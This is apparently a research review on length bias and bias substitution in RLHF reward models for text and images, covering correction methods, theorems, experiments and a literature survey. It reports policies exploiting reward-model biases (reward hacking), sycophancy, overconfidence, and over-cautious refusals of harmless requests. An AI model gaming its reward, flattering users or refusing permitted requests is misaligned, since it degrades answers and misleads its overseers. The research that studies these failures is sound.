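Before reinforcement learning, the developers of MiniMax-M1 tried fixes such as using training answers of more varied lengths, adding examples designed to mislead the reward model, and changing its architecture. Because these often failed, they began to monitor the policy throughout training. If answers grew longer without solving more tasks or showing deeper reasoning, the developers stopped to recalibrate the reward model. They also limited extreme rewards.

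Monitoring can reveal problems that a fixed test set misses, because it uses the answers that the current policy writes. However, it needs a measure of success that doesn't share the reward model's bias. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but it usually can't check the quality of an essay or a poem, so developers would need regular human judgements. Monitoring also detects a problem only after the policy has started to exploit it, and developers may have to return to an earlier version.

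### Which methods suit both text and images

Counterfactual augmentation and DynaCF's weighting could work for both text and images, provided developers can change one feature without changing the others. This is easier for an image's colour than for a text's length, because ordinary software can adjust saturation without altering what the image shows, while changing a text's length often changes its information too.

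Projection, which removes a chosen direction from a model's internal vector, should also work for image reward models. HPSv3 and the Arena image reward model turn a picture and its prompt into a vector, as text reward models do with an answer. Developers could find a colour direction by comparing the vectors for vivid and muted versions of the same pictures. For PickScore and HPSv2, they could remove this direction from the picture's vector before multiplying it by the text vector. The main risk, as with sycophancy, is removing a preference that is sometimes correct, since strong colour suits a picture of a carnival but not one of fog.

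Score corrections need only a numerical measure of the feature, and researchers have used them for length in text and attractive faces in images. Rank averaging, fault detection and monitoring can also work for both text and images, although each needs models or measurements suited to the medium. ODIN's approach could also separate colour from quality if developers replaced length with a measure of saturation.

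SRPO depends on scoring the same picture under different descriptions, and its simple formula applies to reward models built on CLIP. A text reward model could likewise score the same answer under two different requests, but its score isn't a product of two vectors, so a bias may be less likely to cancel out.

GR³ is the hardest method to transfer to images. Shorter text saves reading time and computation, so preferring the shorter of two equally good answers makes sense. Neither vivid nor muted colour has a comparable advantage, and dividing the reward by saturation would push every picture towards grey. A colour correction therefore needs a target that depends on the prompt.

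## Whether removing one bias strengthens another

Most corrections target a single feature, so the policy can still gain reward from others, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing the reward for one feature can therefore strengthen another. They call this bias substitution and argue that the usual tests of a correction can't detect it.

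### Why the features are linked

Language models sometimes write longer answers when they are unsure, so a length penalty can encourage them to drop their hedges. Reward models already tend to penalize hedges.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. In every case, other users had judged the writer to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty would favour sycophancy among these answers. But when sycophancy was measured by whether the models sided with the writer in a separate yes-or-no verdict, it had no reliable relationship with the length of the full answer.

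Two biases can also increase together. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mohammad Beigi and colleagues, in which a policy trained to exploit only one of sycophancy and length bias also showed more of the other. Where that happens, penalizing length might reduce flattery as well as padding. A correlation between two features therefore suggests that changing one may change the other, but developers have to check the direction in their own policy's answers.

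### Why a correction can fail after training

Developers usually estimate a correction on a fixed set of outputs, called the audit distribution. The standard correction in *Reward Bias Substitution* approximates the reward model's score as a weighted sum of listed features, then subtracts the part due to length. On the audit outputs, this makes the weight on length exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A test for length bias on those same outputs will therefore always show success.

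The outputs a policy produces after training (the policy-induced distribution) can differ in two important ways. One is how the reward model responds to their length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found that scores stop rising with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. Suppose a developer estimates a slope of 0.002 points per token on short answers and subtracts it everywhere. Among answers of 300 to 400 tokens, where the original score hardly depends on length, the correction penalizes each additional 100 tokens by 0.2 points.

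The relationship between features also matters. Training shifts a feature according to its covariance with the score, so if confidence and length are correlated in the starting model's answers, the change in confidence depends partly on the score's weight on length. The audit answers may come from other models and have a different correlation between the two.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score, using the same starting model and β for both. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature changed other than the one the correction targets.

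| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A feature is unwanted if it doesn't help predict true quality once the other features are known. In the table, any change in such a feature is a side effect, including a decrease. For example, a length correction that also makes a policy less sycophantic counts as having one, although most developers would welcome it.

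Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality. Developers can tell which by trying weaker corrections. If a weaker correction produces better answers than no correction, the original was too strong.

### Same test results, different outcomes

The paper's first theorem is that no score computed only on the audit distribution, such as ranking accuracy, win rate or correlation with length, can always distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This also holds for any combination of such scores, even if the test includes the true quality of every audit answer. The proof keeps the audit data, the reward model and the correction the same, and changes only the starting policy.

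In a small example adapted from the proof, a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, but true quality is accuracy alone. The three are uncorrelated in the audit data, and the correction removes length from the score. Four developers use the corrected score with β = 1 and different starting models. In each starting model's answers, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, but length may be correlated with either.

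| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Model C's long answers tend to sound less sure than its short ones. Under the original score, the reward for confidence raises average confidence by 1, but the reward for length lowers it by 0.5. The correction removes the reward for length, so confidence rises by the full 1. This model's long answers are also slightly more accurate, so the correction reduces the gain in accuracy from 1.1 to 1.0. An audit gives all four developers the same result because it does not depend on the starting model.

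According to the second theorem, researchers can identify the outcome by measuring the average true quality and the average of each unwanted feature under both trained policies. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, which is in terms of those averages, but the theorem is still a useful guide to what to measure.

The proof of the first theorem assumes normally distributed features, scores that are weighted sums, and policies that reach the exact optimum under the KL penalty. These simplifications matter little, because a few counterexamples are enough to show that audit scores can't guarantee success. The second theorem's assumptions matter more in practice, because researchers must be able to measure true quality and know which features are unwanted.

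Audit scores still have some use despite the first theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning. A benchmark can therefore help developers choose a reward model, even if it doesn't show how a particular correction will affect their policy.

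Developers can partly get around the theorem if the audit answers come from the starting policy. They can then weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models for each value of λ, using different random seeds.

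They then asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. They also gave it multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. To measure sycophancy, they challenged its answers and recorded how often it abandoned a correct one.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
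| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the penalty at λ = 8, answers became shorter, but the models also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Their stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the decline. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change detectably. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

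The paper classifies the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution. The figures fit that definition, but accuracy fell more than confidence rose. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for the other 0.04.

The experiment doesn't establish why accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the policy shifted toward confidence because the reward model rewards it, but they didn't test this. They also didn't count refusals, which would register as wrong answers. Training on the length penalty alone would be a useful control. If confidence still rose, the reward model would not be the cause.

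The size of the effect is uncertain too. With only four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It also used a fixed additive penalty, which Li and colleagues found more damaging than GR³, so the result may not apply to gentler corrections.

A policy could also exploit this reward model through features other than confidence. Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with pairs of equally long answers and compared its scores with a language model's judgements. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 features that the language model judged unfavourably, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

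### Re-testing two published corrections

The researchers also re-tested two corrections for length bias. LOESS calibration subtracts a fitted length curve from the score, and Fein and colleagues' null-space projection removes a length direction from the reward model's internal state. Three of the five people who developed the projection method also worked on the re-test, so it isn't an independent comparison of the two methods.

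A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models picked the best one with and without each correction. On AlpacaEval's chat prompts, the LOESS correction worked as intended across the pooled answers, cutting the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

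The table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model. The length-adjusted win rates show how often a judge preferred answers chosen with the correction over those chosen without it.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, LOESS | Correlation, projection | Win rate, LOESS | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
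| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

LOESS reversed the preference for length in all three Skywork models. It made the chosen answers significantly worse for two reward models and better for two others. Projection brought all five correlations closer to zero. It made the chosen answers better for four reward models but worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

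On grade-school mathematics problems, LOESS instead left all five reward models favouring longer solutions. This is probably because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores, so a curve fitted across problems adds undeserved points to the longer of two solutions to the same problem. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose correctly 71.5% of the time without LOESS and 67.9% with it.

These results show that a correction can pass a pooled test and still make best-of-n choices worse. They don't show bias substitution, because the researchers measured no feature other than length. Overcorrection could equally explain the drops in quality. Most of the differences in win rate are small, and the researchers used LOESS with its default settings. In the original tests by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, training with DPO on LOESS-corrected scores raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 percentage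 points, so the same correction can work well in other conditions.

### A survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success as they define it.

- For five papers, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. For two of them, LOESS and projection, this evidence comes from the re-tests.
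- Another twelve reported that the correction produced better outputs, but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's outputs.

Balancing the training data so that longer answers no longer win more often clearly failed in a test by Yuyan Bu and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o preferred the policy that used the reward model trained on balanced data in 25% of comparisons, and the policy that used the ordinary reward model in 45%. With balancing, average answer length fell from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it.

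The survey shows gaps in the published evidence, not that the methods failed. Several papers measured length or refusals after training, but none measured confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

The standard is also hard to meet. A paper fails it if any listed feature changes by more than its margin of error, so a longer list produces more false alarms. If ten independent features are each tested at the 5% level and the correction affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to miss a real substitution.

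### Evidence from other groups

Yuchun Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar length penalty on three larger language models with another reward model. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, GPT-4's ratings of the answers still declined late in training, and the main remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. This supports the claim that penalizing length leaves other faults open to exploitation. But Miao and colleagues didn't compare refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have increased them. Excessive caution is nearly the opposite of the overconfidence in the newer experiment, which suggests that the outcome of penalizing length is hard to predict.

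George Wang and colleagues found another example in 2026 when they reweighted a reward model's training pairs to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 percentage points. The researchers traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. With less weight on those pairs, the reward model began to favour refusals of harmless requests. They didn't train a policy on this reward model, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

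For images, the closest precedent involves classifiers rather than reward models. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found that correcting a classifier's reliance on one misleading cue could increase its reliance on another that nobody had labelled.

Corrections for image generators have also had side effects, such as the flatter backgrounds in Ban and colleagues' experiment and the lower aesthetic ratings with ArtifactReward. Neither result shows that one unwanted feature replaced another.

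Mannering and colleagues checked their correction for attractive faces on pictures that generators had already made. A more direct test would be to train one generator on the corrected score and another on the original, then compare the apparent age, gender and race of the faces, the smoothness of the skin and the fit to the prompt. If training on the corrected score made the faces less attractive but younger, that would be a visual counterpart of the length-penalty result.

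### What a convincing test would report

Drawing on the recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a convincing test of a correction would include the following:

- **Optimized outputs.** Researchers would train policies on the original and corrected scores, or at least compare best-of-n choices, using two or more starting models from different families.
- **An independent measure of quality.** This could be answers checked against known facts, or careful human judgements. Another reward model may share the bias.
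- **Other features.** For text, the list should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably refusals and formatting. For images, it could include saturation, brightness, detail and facial features. Researchers should choose the list before training and give a margin of error for each result.
- **The spread of the scores.** If a correction shrinks the spread, a policy may change less simply because the optimization is weaker.
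- **Several strengths of the correction.** This would show whether a weaker version avoids the damage.
- **More than one audit set.** A correction estimated from human choices may differ from one estimated from a language model's choices.

Even then, the result would cover only the listed features. People should also inspect a sample of the outputs, because a policy may have learned to exploit something that nobody thought to measure.
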